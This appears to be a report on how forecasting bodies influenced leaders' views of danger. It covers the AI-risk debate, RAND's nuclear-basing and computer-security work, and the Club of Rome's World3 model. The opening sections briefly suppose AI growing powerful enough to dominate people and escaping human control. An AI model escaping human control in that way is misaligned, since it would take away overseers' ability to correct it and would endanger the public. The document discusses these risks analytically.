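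Defenders reply that a closed group can still be right, and that the worry predates the group and extends beyond it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that capable machines might come to dominate people. Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that AI pioneers now take the prospect of superintelligence seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, for example, became known for university research on neural networks long before they warned of extreme risks. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it independently than if they absorbed the community's arguments. The tournament also suggests that more contact with outsiders wouldn't end the dispute, since months of argument between the two groups changed few minds.

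Leaders have also heard from people who are less worried. In *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of the New York Times podcast *The Ezra Klein Show*, Narayanan discussed an essay that the show notes call "extremely influential".

### What AI progress changes

AI has advanced faster than most sceptics expected. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it happened in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, until then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone using the tournament's risk estimates to prefer the superforecasters' figures. The Olympiad result weakens that advice, although it doesn't prove the AI experts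 right about extinction.

AI can cause a catastrophe only if it becomes powerful enough to do so and people then fail to control it. Suppose two people thought in 2022 that such AI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, and both now say 60 per cent. If the first thinks such AI would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, their estimate of the overall risk rises from 2 to 12 per cent. If the second puts that chance at 0.2 per cent, their estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.12 per cent. Both estimates increase sixfold, but the first is still a hundred times the second. So AI progress undermines low estimates that assumed AI would stay weak much more than those based on confidence in human control.

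Some critics still hold the first kind of view. Newport (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that many key innovations are missing. Williams is sympathetic to scepticism but thinks its best arguments now concern only the speed and scale of change. He thinks the people he calls "crazy" are right about the direction.

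*AI as Normal Technology* is harder to test this way, because Narayanan and Kapoor expected fast progress in the laboratory and slow effects outside it. They did predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The progress in AI does not weaken the complaint about neglected harms at all. A more capable model does not help a woman rejected by a biased hiring program, and wider use of AI may put more people in her position.

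Insularity may matter more now that companies hold much of the important evidence. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an evaluator with close ties to the industry. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made two years' worth of progress in one, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Outsiders could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis themselves, but a minister who wants to know how fast AI is improving itself has to trust the company and the evaluators it chose.

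## The view that they serve interests already in power

The complaint that powerful organisations pay for forecasts that suit them is nearly as old as the field. In 1969 the journalist Robert Jungk and the peace researcher Johan Galtung wrote that governments, armed forces and large corporations had ordered and financed at least four fifths of all work on the future. They feared that these groups would monopolise knowledge of the future, and that rich countries would decide what poor ones should become. *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (Andersson, 2012) quotes them in its history of the dispute over whether prediction should serve control or protest. The four-fifths figure was an estimate by two campaigners, and the source of a study's funding doesn't show how much the funder shaped it. Historians and sociologists have since argued more broadly that foresight is primarily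 a tool of influence and only secondarily a source of knowledge.

### From predicting the future to shaping it

RAND's forecasters began with a grander ambition. In 1967 Helmer promised a science that would let people handle social and political problems as confidently as those in physics and chemistry. In *Intellectuals Melancholia*, a review of Andersson's *The Future of the World* (2018), the sociologist Jens Beckert (2021) dates the turn from prediction to influence to the 1950s. By his account, futurologists realised then that nobody could know the future but that images of it were powerful instruments for governing. Helmer made his promise later, which fits badly with this dating, though perhaps some forecasters held both beliefs at once.

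Gordon and Helmer listed among the objections to their method that a forecast can bring about what it describes. This is a problem for anyone who only wants to predict, because publishing the forecast can change the outcome. In *The Future Factory*, an essay for economic sociology_the european electronic newsletter (2019), Andersson writes that among futurists this old logical problem "became a virtue". If a forecast changes what people do, whoever makes it can steer them. Andersson adds that RAND's forecasters, in looking for the best possible future, gave priority to their own tastes.

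Soviet forecasters reasoned in much the same way. Igor Bestuzhev-Lada, who directed a section for social prediction at the Academy of Sciences, wanted to know how to make people act decisively to "create their desired future". Andersson writes that the phrase could have come from Helmer but had more sinister implications in a country where planners often remade society by force.

During the 1980s and 1990s, according to *The Future Factory*, futurists in the West moved away from established social science and into a growing market for advice. Their clients now include the United Nations, the European Union, the World Economic Forum and the world's largest corporations. These organisations have the money and authority to act on the images of the future they buy.

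### How a forecast can make itself true

Beckert (2016), in *Imagined Futures*, explains why such images matter in an economy. In the summary Andersson (2017) gives in *The power of the future*, Beckert argues that investors cannot know what will happen, so they rely on "fictional expectations", believable stories that let them act as if they knew. A story that many people believe coordinates their decisions, and when it stops being credible, another replaces it.

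Suppose a chipmaker, a power company and a data-centre builder are each deciding whether to expand. A firm that expands gains 5 if the other two also expand and loses 10 if they don't, so expanding is worthwhile only if the chance that the others will expand is more than two thirds. All three firms put that chance at 50 per cent, which gives expanding an expected loss of 2.5, so they wait. Then a respected institute forecasts that the country's computing capacity will double by 2030. Each firm knows that the others have read the forecast and raises its estimate to 80 per cent. Expanding now has an expected gain of 2, so all three firms build, and capacity doubles.

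The institute knew nothing about the technology that the firms didn't, yet anyone who later checked its record would find an accurate forecast. A good record alone therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster had insight or influenced the outcome. That influence has limits, because the investment won't pay off if the chips don't work or customers don't buy them, whatever the firms believe.

A warning can help cause the event it predicts. Jungk thought the American forecasters were dangerously close to producing the clash between the superpowers that they were predicting, and critics of AI forecasting now raise a similar worry about an AI race. But a warning can also prevent the event by leading people to take precautions, as supporters of the early-warning view hope.

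Andersson's main disagreement with Beckert is about power. Beckert treats forecasts as stories about what might happen, which help keep capitalism stable and dynamic. Andersson replies that many are authoritative statements of what must happen, and that they tend to be "backed up by resourceful interests". One of Andersson's examples is the period before the financial crisis, when forecasts that systematically played down risk allowed false beliefs to grow. This view differs from the complaint that forecasters exaggerate danger, because a bank or a company selling a hazardous technology often benefits more from a reassuring forecast than from an alarming one.

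Beckert has moved some way towards this position. In his review of Andersson's book, he writes that people who control images of the future can direct decisions and close off alternatives, and that the futurologists' beliefs have "a second life" among Silicon Valley entrepreneurs. He argues that decisions based on the entrepreneurs' promises about AI shape society, whether or not the entrepreneurs can keep them. However, he doesn't think a good story is enough. *Where Have All the Futures Gone?*, the New Institute's announcement of one of his talks, says that the power of such visions depends on social conditions. In the example of the three firms, the forecast worked because the firms had money to invest and trusted the institute.

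### Creating the future or buying cover

People who say that foresight serves the powerful often conflate two claims. The stronger claim is that forecasts create the future they describe by changing what people believe and do. The weaker claim is that leaders buy forecasts to justify decisions they have already made, and their beliefs don't change.

*The Future Factory* opens with Nathaniel Rich's novel *Odds Against Tomorrow*, in which American companies hire futurists after a disaster destroys Seattle. The companies want to be able to tell a court that they tried to predict the next disaster, though they don't expect the futurists to succeed. Another novel discussed in the essay has a futurist who can lecture to a pesticide manufacturer one day and to organic farmers the next, and get a standing ovation from both. Andersson reports having met several people like him, but finds most futurists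 duller, occupied with routine forecasting for governments and companies. By the end, the essay makes a much larger claim, that by influencing what others do, "one's desired image of the future can become real".

The strong version of this view implies that beliefs change a great deal, and the weak version implies that they hardly change. Both can be true only if the person who commissions a report is not its audience. For example, a minister who already wants more data centres might commission a forecast that demand for them is unstoppable, learn nothing from it, and use it to persuade investors and local councils.

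If leaders commission forecasts only to justify their decisions, foresight institutions have neither improved nor damaged leaders' estimates of danger, although a leader who can point to a consultant's report may feel less need to think. If leaders are themselves the audience, the institutions may have changed leaders' judgment a great deal, and a self-fulfilling forecast could make leaders' predictions more accurate while making their choices worse.

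### What archives and interviews could settle

The dated records that would prove influence could also tell the two versions apart.

| Evidence | If the forecast changed leaders' plans | If leaders bought it as cover |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes from before the forecast | Leaders were undecided or planned something else | Leaders had already chosen |
| Correspondence about drafts | Leaders argue about the reasoning | Leaders ask for a particular conclusion |
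| Budgets afterwards | Spending shifts and uses the forecast's figures | Spending follows the earlier plan |
| A forecast they dislike | They revise the plan or try to refute it | They file it and carry on |

Historians often lack such records. When Andersson wrote in 2012, key archives were closed, most of the papers from Jungk and Galtung's organisation had disappeared, and some important documents had turned up in garages and storage rooms.

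Interviews can be unreliable, because a leader who commissioned foresight work for political cover has every reason to describe it as a serious inquiry, and a consultant has every reason to claim influence. But interviews can still recover details that the files leave out. In 1972, futurists were founding a world federation at a conference in Bucharest sponsored by the government of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu. Two of the federation's later presidents told Andersson that the organisers wanted its name to include the plural "futures", and that a Communist Party representative stood up to object that this broke with doctrine. A handwritten account by one of the organisers doesn't mention the dispute.

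Shell left fuller records than most. In *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), Andersson used the company's scenario papers, held in Oxford, to examine why it wanted scenarios. OPEC and the Club of Rome were both describing oil as a limited resource. Andersson concludes that Shell used scenarios to answer them with images of a future in which innovation overcame such limits. A 1979 planning document on protests against large industrial projects recommended involving local people in the planning, so that they would feel they were "creating their own future".

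This is good evidence that Shell's planners wanted to influence people, and some evidence against the weak version. From 1974 they systematically interviewed the company's managers to get them to stop regretting what they had lost to OPEC and consider exploring elsewhere. Planners who were only supplying cover would have had no reason to do this. But the papers contain much less evidence about whether the managers changed their minds, and almost none about officials outside the company. Shell sent its first scenarios to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to OPEC, and a researcher would look for an effect in those governments' own files.

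The Oxford papers also have gaps. They barely mention the climate effects of burning oil, and they do not include a confidential report on greenhouse gases that Shell's planners wrote in 1988. *Ghost in a Shell* therefore concludes that the scenario papers neither prove nor disprove that Shell tried to dismiss early warnings about the climate.

### Sponsors who did not get what they wanted

The Ford Foundation's disappointment with a project it funded is evidence against the view that foresight simply served its sponsors. In the early 1960s, the American charity began paying the French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel to study the future of democratic institutions, partly to offer developing countries a liberal alternative to Marxist planning. It sent him to Poona in India to open a second office. De Jouvenel soon lost interest in detailed studies of Asia and Africa and wrote a philosophical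 book about conjecture. People at the foundation complained that he had strayed from its purpose, and it did not renew the grant when it ran out in 1967. Another historian suggests a different reason, that American interest in France had declined after France left NATO's military command in 1966.

The episode shows that a funder could fail to control what a futurist wrote, and also how funders can shape a field without controlling anyone. Suppose 100 research groups start work, and half reach conclusions that their funders like. If funders renew 90 per cent of those groups' grants in each round and 50 per cent of the rest, about 36 of the favoured groups and 6 of the others will remain after three rounds. About 85 per cent of the surviving groups would then hold views that suit their funders, even though no researcher had changed what they wrote.

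Futurists also disagreed too sharply to have served one set of interests. Jungk compared the American forecasters to cowboys in a new Wild West. The forecaster Erich Jantsch wrote to Jungk that he would rather stay at home than let Jungk drag him into "this mess", meaning Jungk's politics. Dayé (2021), in *The Cultural Embedding of Foreknowledge in Modern Society*, quotes the letter from a book by Andersson, who also emphasizes how varied the field was. Forecasts of a fragile, interdependent world also encouraged the peace and environmental movements, neither of which was in power. This variety doesn't refute the claim that foresight is a tool of influence, but critics have to show whose interests a particular institution served.

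Dayé complains that the book "exemplifies—rather than analyzes" this variety. He also lists factual mistakes, including Helmer's birthplace and a claim that the futurist Barbara Marx Hubbard had married the founder of Scientology. These mistakes don't bear directly on the thesis, but an argument about what many individuals intended depends on accurate facts about those people, so the mistakes are a reason to check the book's details against other histories.

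Riel Miller, who writes from inside futures studies, calls Andersson's history "a significant contribution" in *Jenny Andersson, The Future of the World* (2022), but remarks that people often use hindsight to tell history as an unfolding story. Hindsight is a problem for Andersson's thesis because a historian who knows that Silicon Valley later took up the futurologists' ideas can easily conclude that events were heading there, although people in 1965 may not have seen it that way.

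### Interested forecasts can be right

A forecast that serves someone's interests can still be true. Shell, for example, gained from alerting governments to OPEC's power over oil, and the 1973 oil price shock did happen.

An institution's interests affect how much a leader should learn from its forecasts. If it would have issued the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is weak evidence, and the leader needs to examine the reasoning behind it. A conclusion that the institution's sponsor would rather not hear deserves more weight. In the 1980s Shell's planners fell out with the company's management after reaching a conclusion unwelcome to an oil company, that the age of dependence on cheap fossil fuels was ending.

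## Did RAND change how officials saw nuclear and computer danger?

In 1953 RAND told its sponsor, the US Air Force, that the plan for basing its nuclear bombers would leave them exposed to destruction on the ground. The conclusion was unwelcome, as was the one Shell's planners gave their company thirty years later. This case comes close to meeting all four conditions for influence: officials encountered the idea, their beliefs changed, events alone would not have changed them, and a decision followed. There is weaker evidence that RAND changed presidents' views of nuclear war or that its warnings about computers had an effect.

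### The bomber bases

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the country's nuclear bombers, should base its aircraft overseas. The existing plan was to move the bombers in a crisis from about 30 bases in the United States to about 70 installations abroad, generally closer to Soviet targets. Congress had already approved $3.5 billion in a single year for bases at home and overseas. Albert Wohlstetter, a logician, led the study.

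*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared ways of basing US bombers by four distances: from a base to its targets, to the best points for entering Soviet airspace, to its supplies, and to the airfields from which the enemy could attack it. A base near the Soviet Union saves fuel on the way to the target, but it is far from its supplies, and Soviet bombers can reach it with little warning. The study recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using simple overseas bases mainly for refuelling, which exposed fewer aircraft to attack and cost less.

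Many officers resisted at first. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) reports that the team gave briefings for several months, and that by late 1953 the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion and begun planning to move its primary bases home. In its final report of April 1954, the team changed "programmed" to "formerly programmed" when describing the old plan. *Nuclear Heuristics* is a friendly source, since it collects writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, with commentaries from colleagues and students. But the changed wording is dated evidence, which claims of influence usually lack.

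The third condition is the doubtful one. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953, during the briefings, and the test may have helped persuade the Air Force. The lower cost could also have won over officers who were no more worried about an attack than before. The Air Force's own Air Defense Command had also completed a study in February 1953 that pointed to the same weakness. Even so, the Air Force gave up an already funded plan within a year of hearing a specific alternative, without being forced to by an accident or attack.

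### A force that invites attack

The first study was about bases, and its importance for deterrence became clear only as the work went on. RAND's follow-up, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), directly examined what would be left of SAC after a surprise attack. Wohlstetter's team argued that only the part of a force that would survive an attack can deter an enemy.

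Suppose a country keeps 1,000 bombers on a few open airfields, and an enemy's surprise attack would destroy 95 per cent of them. It could strike back with 50. If it bought another 1,000 and parked them on the same airfields, it could strike back with 100. If it instead sheltered 500 of the original bombers so well that they all survived, it could strike back with 525. A large unprotected force endangers its owner because the enemy can win by striking first, but not otherwise. "We would invite his attack," the team wrote.

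One hypothetical attack the team analysed for 1961 involved some 500 Soviet bombers. American radar detected them more than four hours before they reached their targets, and the defences shot down most of them. About 120 still got through, and only 12 per cent of SAC's aircraft took off ready for combat, because crews, bombs and fuel were not in place in time. These were favourable assumptions, since an enemy could fly round the end of the radar line and arrive with much less warning.

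Senior officials had taken comfort from war games in which the United States always managed to hit back. RAND objected that the games' designers had fixed the amount of warning in advance and sent the attackers straight at the strongest defences, when a sensible enemy would go around them. RAND's analysis corrected the complacency these games had created among leaders.

The team proposed about fifty remedies, costing roughly 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. Under one, called Fail-Safe, bombers would take off on an ambiguous warning and fly to a set point, then turn back unless they received an order to continue, so a false alarm would waste fuel but not start a war. Another remedy was to put missiles underground. Engineers had assumed that no structure could withstand a blast pressure above 30 or 40 pounds per square inch, until Paul Weidlinger, an engineer working with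 the team, designed a silo that could withstand 200.

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) brought the argument to the public, and *Foreign Affairs* published a version in January 1959. It challenged the common belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. Wohlstetter argued that, to retaliate, a force has to survive the first strike, receive an order, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy protected targets. If 80 per cent of the remaining force gets through each stage, about a third of the original force completes all five. If only 10 per cent survives the first strike and the other rates stay the same, about 4 per cent does.

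The physicist P. M. S. Blackett, whose views the essay had criticised, replied in 1962 that Wohlstetter had never imagined being the person who had to order such an attack. Wohlstetter had argued only that in a bad enough crisis, such as a revolt spreading through Eastern Europe, an attack might look less risky to Soviet leaders than doing nothing. The precedent was Japan in 1941, whose planners debated whether an attack on Pearl Harbor had a 60 or a 40 per cent chance of success, leaned towards the lower figure and went ahead. Eleven days before the attack, American staff officers had judged a Japanese move improbable because it was too risky.

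Pearl Harbor shows that governments take gambles that outsiders consider absurd. It is a weaker guide to how often they would gamble with nuclear weapons, because Japan risked a long war, while a Soviet leader risked losing Moscow the same day. RAND had shown that an attack could succeed, but not that anyone was likely to try it. The 1956 report made this distinction and denied that an attack was imminent, though a frightened reader could easily miss the distinction.

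### The Gaither report

A panel on civil defence brought the worry about SAC to President Eisenhower in November 1957. The US Army War College publication War Room describes the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, as a founder of RAND, and RAND's Herman Kahn was a consultant. More than ninety people took part. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, they decided early on to draw on the many existing studies rather than "try for invention".

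This way of spreading an idea is efficient but does little to check whether it is true. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that John McCloy, a member of the panel's advisory committee, told the council he had never visited SAC's headquarters and had to take other people's word that the bombers were vulnerable. He added that if they were, the government must certainly protect them.

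The panel wrote that the Soviet threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960, and took its figures for Soviet strength from the intelligence agencies. It asked for better protection of the bombers, more missiles and a nationwide programme of fallout shelters. Eisenhower declined most of these requests. According to the foreword to the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), a congressional reprint of the panel's report, defence spending rose only slightly and there was no immediate effect on nuclear programmes or civil defence. In January 1958 the president did approve a series of further reports on missile and air defence, retaliatory forces and shelters.

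RAND's influence on Eisenhower therefore meets the first condition, but it is hard to show that it meets the others, partly because the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a month before the panel reported. The launch alone would have raised alarm in Washington. The panel's warning also reached the public, even though its report was secret, because *The Washington Post* had published most of the recommendations by the time the National Security Council discussed the departments' comments on the report.

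### Who counted the missiles

During the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of allowing a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach the United States from Soviet territory. The numbers behind the claim came from the intelligence agencies, whose estimates differed widely. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists each agency's 1960 forecasts. By September 1961 the agencies had much better evidence about Soviet test ranges and launch sites, and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives their new figures.

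| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Other agencies, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |

The CIA's forecast for 1961 was 6 to 15 times the later estimate, and the Air Force's was 8 to 20 times. The Air Force, which would receive most of any new money for bombers and land-based missiles, gave the highest figure every time. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for that money, gave the lowest. Each service may have believed its own forecast, but a president could have guessed whether a forecast was relatively high or low just by knowing which service made it.

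The agencies had assumed that the Soviet Union would build ICBMs as fast as it could. They later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had built 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. The dispute over the missile gap was therefore about a danger to American cities that was smaller than people thought, while most of the Soviet missile force threatened America's allies.

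RAND did not produce the count, and Wohlstetter rejected the idea of a gap. In a memo on Kennedy's speeches, written around 1960 and reprinted by Zarate and Sokolski, Wohlstetter objected that comparing the two sides' missiles before an attack does not show what would survive one. A country with more missiles could still be unable to retaliate, and one with fewer could be perfectly safe. Wohlstetter also objected that the word "gap" suggested a short period of danger followed by safety, whereas protecting the force would take continuing effort.

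But in the memo, Wohlstetter accepted the figures showing that the Soviet missile force was growing faster than the American one, and he called the administration's denial of a "deterrence gap" factually wrong. RAND's earlier work had also depended on official figures. The 1956 team described its estimates of Soviet strength as reasonable to low, which meant low compared with the intelligence estimates. If the intelligence estimates were badly inflated, an analyst could use lower ones and still exaggerate Soviet strength.

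The argument about vulnerability holds up fairly well against this criticism because it never required a huge Soviet force. The team had tested attacks with as few as 56 bombers. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) had also seen that the defences then planned for SAC would be useless against missiles that arrived with essentially no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might have such missiles by the end of the decade, and it did. The inflated count made the danger seem more urgent. In September 1961, most of the agencies decided that the Soviet Union, with 10 to 25 launchers, could destroy a number of American cities but posed only a limited threat to the bombers and missiles that would retaliate, though the Air Force again dissented.

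Kennedy's administration later had to admit that the missile gap had never existed, but it still obtained more money for many of the nuclear programmes that the Gaither panel had wanted. RAND people, including Charles Hitch, who had first hired Wohlstetter, helped to shape its defence policy. Its officials had clearly absorbed the idea that forces must survive a first strike. Yet the wrong number seemed to justify a larger arsenal, when the better argument had been for protecting the forces.

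### Kahn and the war after deterrence fails

Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) dealt with what would happen if deterrence failed. Kahn argued that a war that killed 10 million Americans would differ greatly from one that killed 100 million, and that shelters and planning could determine which the country suffered. The mathematician James Newman, reviewing the book in *Scientific American*, called it "a moral tract on mass murder". Other critics objected on practical grounds that shelters may suggest to an enemy that a country is preparing to fight a nuclear war, and so make one more likely. The congressional foreword to the Gaither report also describes this objection.

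Kahn replied that refusing to think about such a war doesn't prevent it. That is true, but it doesn't answer the practical objection, which depends on how Soviet leaders would have interpreted a shelter programme. The book did poorly on the fourth condition. Kennedy asked Congress for large sums for fallout shelters and did not get them.

### Willis Ware and the shared computer

RAND's warning about computers grew out of machines that several people could use at once. RAND was a pioneer of these machines, according to *RAND Corporation*, a history by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. Before then, a guard at the door could protect a computer because users had to be in the room. On a shared machine, people with different security clearances worked from distant terminals, and only the software kept them out of one another's files. A mistake in that software could let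 a clerk in another city read secret plans without leaving a trace.

Willis Ware, a computer engineer at RAND, described this danger in a 1967 conference paper, *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*. The Pentagon then had Ware chair a task force, and RAND issued the task force's report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, in February 1970. The task force concluded that existing technology could not secure a shared system if some users had no clearance and worked at unprotected terminals. The report remained classified until 1975, so most of the people who built and bought such systems could not read it before then.

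A popular story links Ware to the White House, and the journalist Fred Kaplan tells it in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar. Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who wrote the film *WarGames*, wanted to know whether a teenager could really break into the computers of NORAD, the command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America. They consulted Peter Schwartz, then a futurist at SRI, and telephoned Ware, who said it was possible because some officers left a connection open so they could work from home. President Reagan watched the film in June 1983 and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, whether such a thing could happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and communications.

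Parts of this account have separate support. Lou Cannon's biography of Reagan also describes the president retelling the film's plot to members of Congress, and the directive is dated 17 September 1984. The evidence that the film led to the directive is much weaker. The directive does not mention the film. It deals with foreign governments that intercept American communications, and with terrorists and criminals who might do the same, and it replaced a policy President Carter had adopted in 1977. In 1981, two years before Reagan saw the film, the Pentagon had set up a computer security centre at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In the summer of 1983, newspapers also reported that a group of young people in Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

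So the film probably made a president curious about a problem that specialists were already working on, and may have hurried the directive along, but it was not the sole cause of the policy. Ware's influence is easier to see among those specialists, who had the 1970 report and built on it, than on the president, whom the institute's warning may have reached through the plot of a thriller.

### Two opinions of artificial intelligence

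RAND had no single warning about AI. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw worked there on programs that imitated human problem-solving, and one of their early projects was a chess program. In 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

In 1965 RAND published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought AI researchers were mistaking early successes for progress towards general intelligence. He argued that a chess program has to search through moves one by one, while a good player sees at once which part of the board matters and never considers the rest. Dreyfus was right that programs built from handwritten rules would stall, but later programs that learned from examples overcame many of the limits the paper had attributed to digital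 computers in general.

An official who consulted RAND in the mid-1960s could therefore have come away with either Dreyfus's scepticism or the 1964 forecasting panel's optimism about a high-IQ machine. RAND was honest to publish both, but this makes it almost impossible to trace any government decision to "RAND's view" of AI. The Pentagon's research agency kept funding AI laboratories for years after Dreyfus's attack.

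### The Air Force's interest and the length of the delay

The Air Force paid for the nuclear studies, but it did not simply get the answers it wanted. Wohlstetter's team told the Air Force to abandon a favoured plan and said that matching the Soviet Union plane for plane was irrelevant to deterrence. The team also declined to say whether the country needed more B-52 bombers. The sponsor's interest is easier to see in RAND's choice of question. RAND asked how best to protect the bomber force at whatever budget the government chose, and left aside whether the country should spend the money on bombers at all.

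Readers could also adopt Wohlstetter's alarm without the rest of his argument. He had argued that a bigger force would not help unless it could survive. But the Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which introduced his argument to supporters of the Air Force, drew from it the lesson that American strength must be "overwhelming". A sponsor's supporters can use an institution's work this way even when the institution has kept its independence from the sponsor.

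The Air Force accepted the main conclusion about its bases within months of the first report in March 1953, while 14 years passed between Ware's task force report and Reagan's directive. The Air Force controlled the bombers and could change its own plans, and the safer arrangement was cheaper. No single agency was responsible for computer security. Every department had to pay for it and put up with less convenient machines, to prevent break-ins that most of them had never noticed. The government eventually put the NSA in charge, with authority that extended to civilian agencies, but Congress took much of that authority back with the Computer Security Act of 1987.

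## Did the Club of Rome change what leaders believed about growth and technology?

RAND worked mainly for the government that paid it, while the Club of Rome wanted similar access to leaders without a contract. Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist, and Alexander King, head of science at the OECD (an organisation of industrialised countries), founded the Club in 1968 as a small circle of scientists, officials and business leaders. Anitra Thorhaug, a marine biologist and member, describes its approach as "whispering into the ears of those in power", according to Mbewe, Wambua and Yusuf (2026), in *History of the Club of Rome*.

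Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote the Club's first report, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which sold millions of copies. It argued that growth in population and industry would end within a century, probably in a collapse, unless people chose to stop it first. Politicians soon borrowed its language and a few changed their minds, but governments went on pursuing economic growth.

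### How World3 works

The book's computer model, World3, uses system dynamics, a method that the MIT engineer Jay Forrester invented for studying factories and cities. It tracks five stocks, or quantities that build up and run down: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Flows such as births, deaths, investment and wear raise or lower the stocks. The model starts in 1900, calculates the flows from the current stocks, updates the stocks and repeats these steps until 2100.

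The stocks also affect their own growth. More factories produce more goods, including machines for new factories, so capital grows exponentially, but factories also wear out. Suppose a country has 100 factories, builds 8 a year and loses 5 to wear, for a net gain of 3. As its best ores run out, mining takes more of the country's investment, leaving less for new factories. Once the country can build only 4 a year, the total falls by 1 a year, and the smaller economy can then invest even less.

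Growth can overshoot a limit when its harmful effects are delayed. Suppose a pollutant becomes dangerous at a certain level of emissions, but the harm appears only 20 years later. If emissions grow by 4 per cent a year, they will be more than twice the dangerous level by then, compared with about 22 per cent above it if they grow by 1 per cent. The book compares this to driving, where slow reactions matter much more at high speed. In its simulation of the pesticide DDT, the world begins to phase out spraying in 1970, but the amount in fish keeps rising for more than ten years and returns to its 1970 level only in 1995.

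A population that overshoots its limit can fall back and settle. It collapses if the excess destroys what the population depends on, as when too many deer strip a hillside of plants and the soil washes away.

The authors ran the model with increasingly generous assumptions about technology, most of them starting in 1975.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| No major change (the "standard run") | Scarce resources absorb investment |
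| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new material to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| The same, with crop yields also doubled | Pollution, because industry expands fourfold |
| All of these, with perfect voluntary birth control | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution together |

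In every case growth ends before 2100. The book says its graphs are "not exact predictions" and that the timing means little, but it also says that without major change growth "will certainly stop within the next century". A leader could reasonably take that as a forecast, though no politician of 1972 would still be in office when it could be checked.

### How long a reserve lasts

The book's simplest argument needs no computer. Call this year's use of a metal 1 unit. If use grows continuously at a rate r, total use over T years is (e^(rT) − 1)/r. A reserve that would last s years at present use contains s units, so it runs out when (e^(rT) − 1)/r = s. Solving for T gives:

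T = ln(1 + r·s)/r

In 1970 the world had known reserves of about 775 million tonnes of chromium and mined 1.85 million tonnes a year, enough for about 420 years at that rate. But use was growing by 2.6 per cent a year. If that growth continued, the reserve would last ln(1 + 0.026 × 420)/0.026, or about 95 years, and five times the reserve would last only about 154 years. Halving the growth rate would make the original reserve last about 144 years, almost as long as having five times as much chromium.

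The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on growth continuing. According to the book's table, oil would run out in 20 years at the expected growth rate, or in 50 years with five times the known reserves. Both periods have passed and oil remains plentiful. At the table's growth rate of 3.9 per cent a year, oil use would have increased about sevenfold in 50 years, but it roughly doubled. Known reserves also grow, because companies have little reason to look for ore or oil decades before they need it.

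### Prices and invention

Economists objected that scarcity changes behaviour long before a resource runs out. If copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so builders switch to plastic pipes, scrap dealers collect old wire and mining companies dig poorer ore. The British economist Wilfred Beckerman called *The Limits to Growth* "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense" and said it neglected this mechanism. Seefried (2011) recounts his criticism in *Towards The Limits to Growth?*, a study of the book's reception in West Germany and Britain.

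A research group at the University of Sussex criticised *The Limits to Growth* for "computer fetishism", or too much faith in computer modelling, because a model's results depend on the assumptions that people put into it. One member of the group, Christopher Freeman, called the book "Malthus with a Computer", after the English writer Thomas Malthus, who had warned about population growth and underestimated technical progress. The American economist William Nordhaus made a related criticism of Forrester's earlier world model in *World Dynamics: Measurement without Data* (1973).

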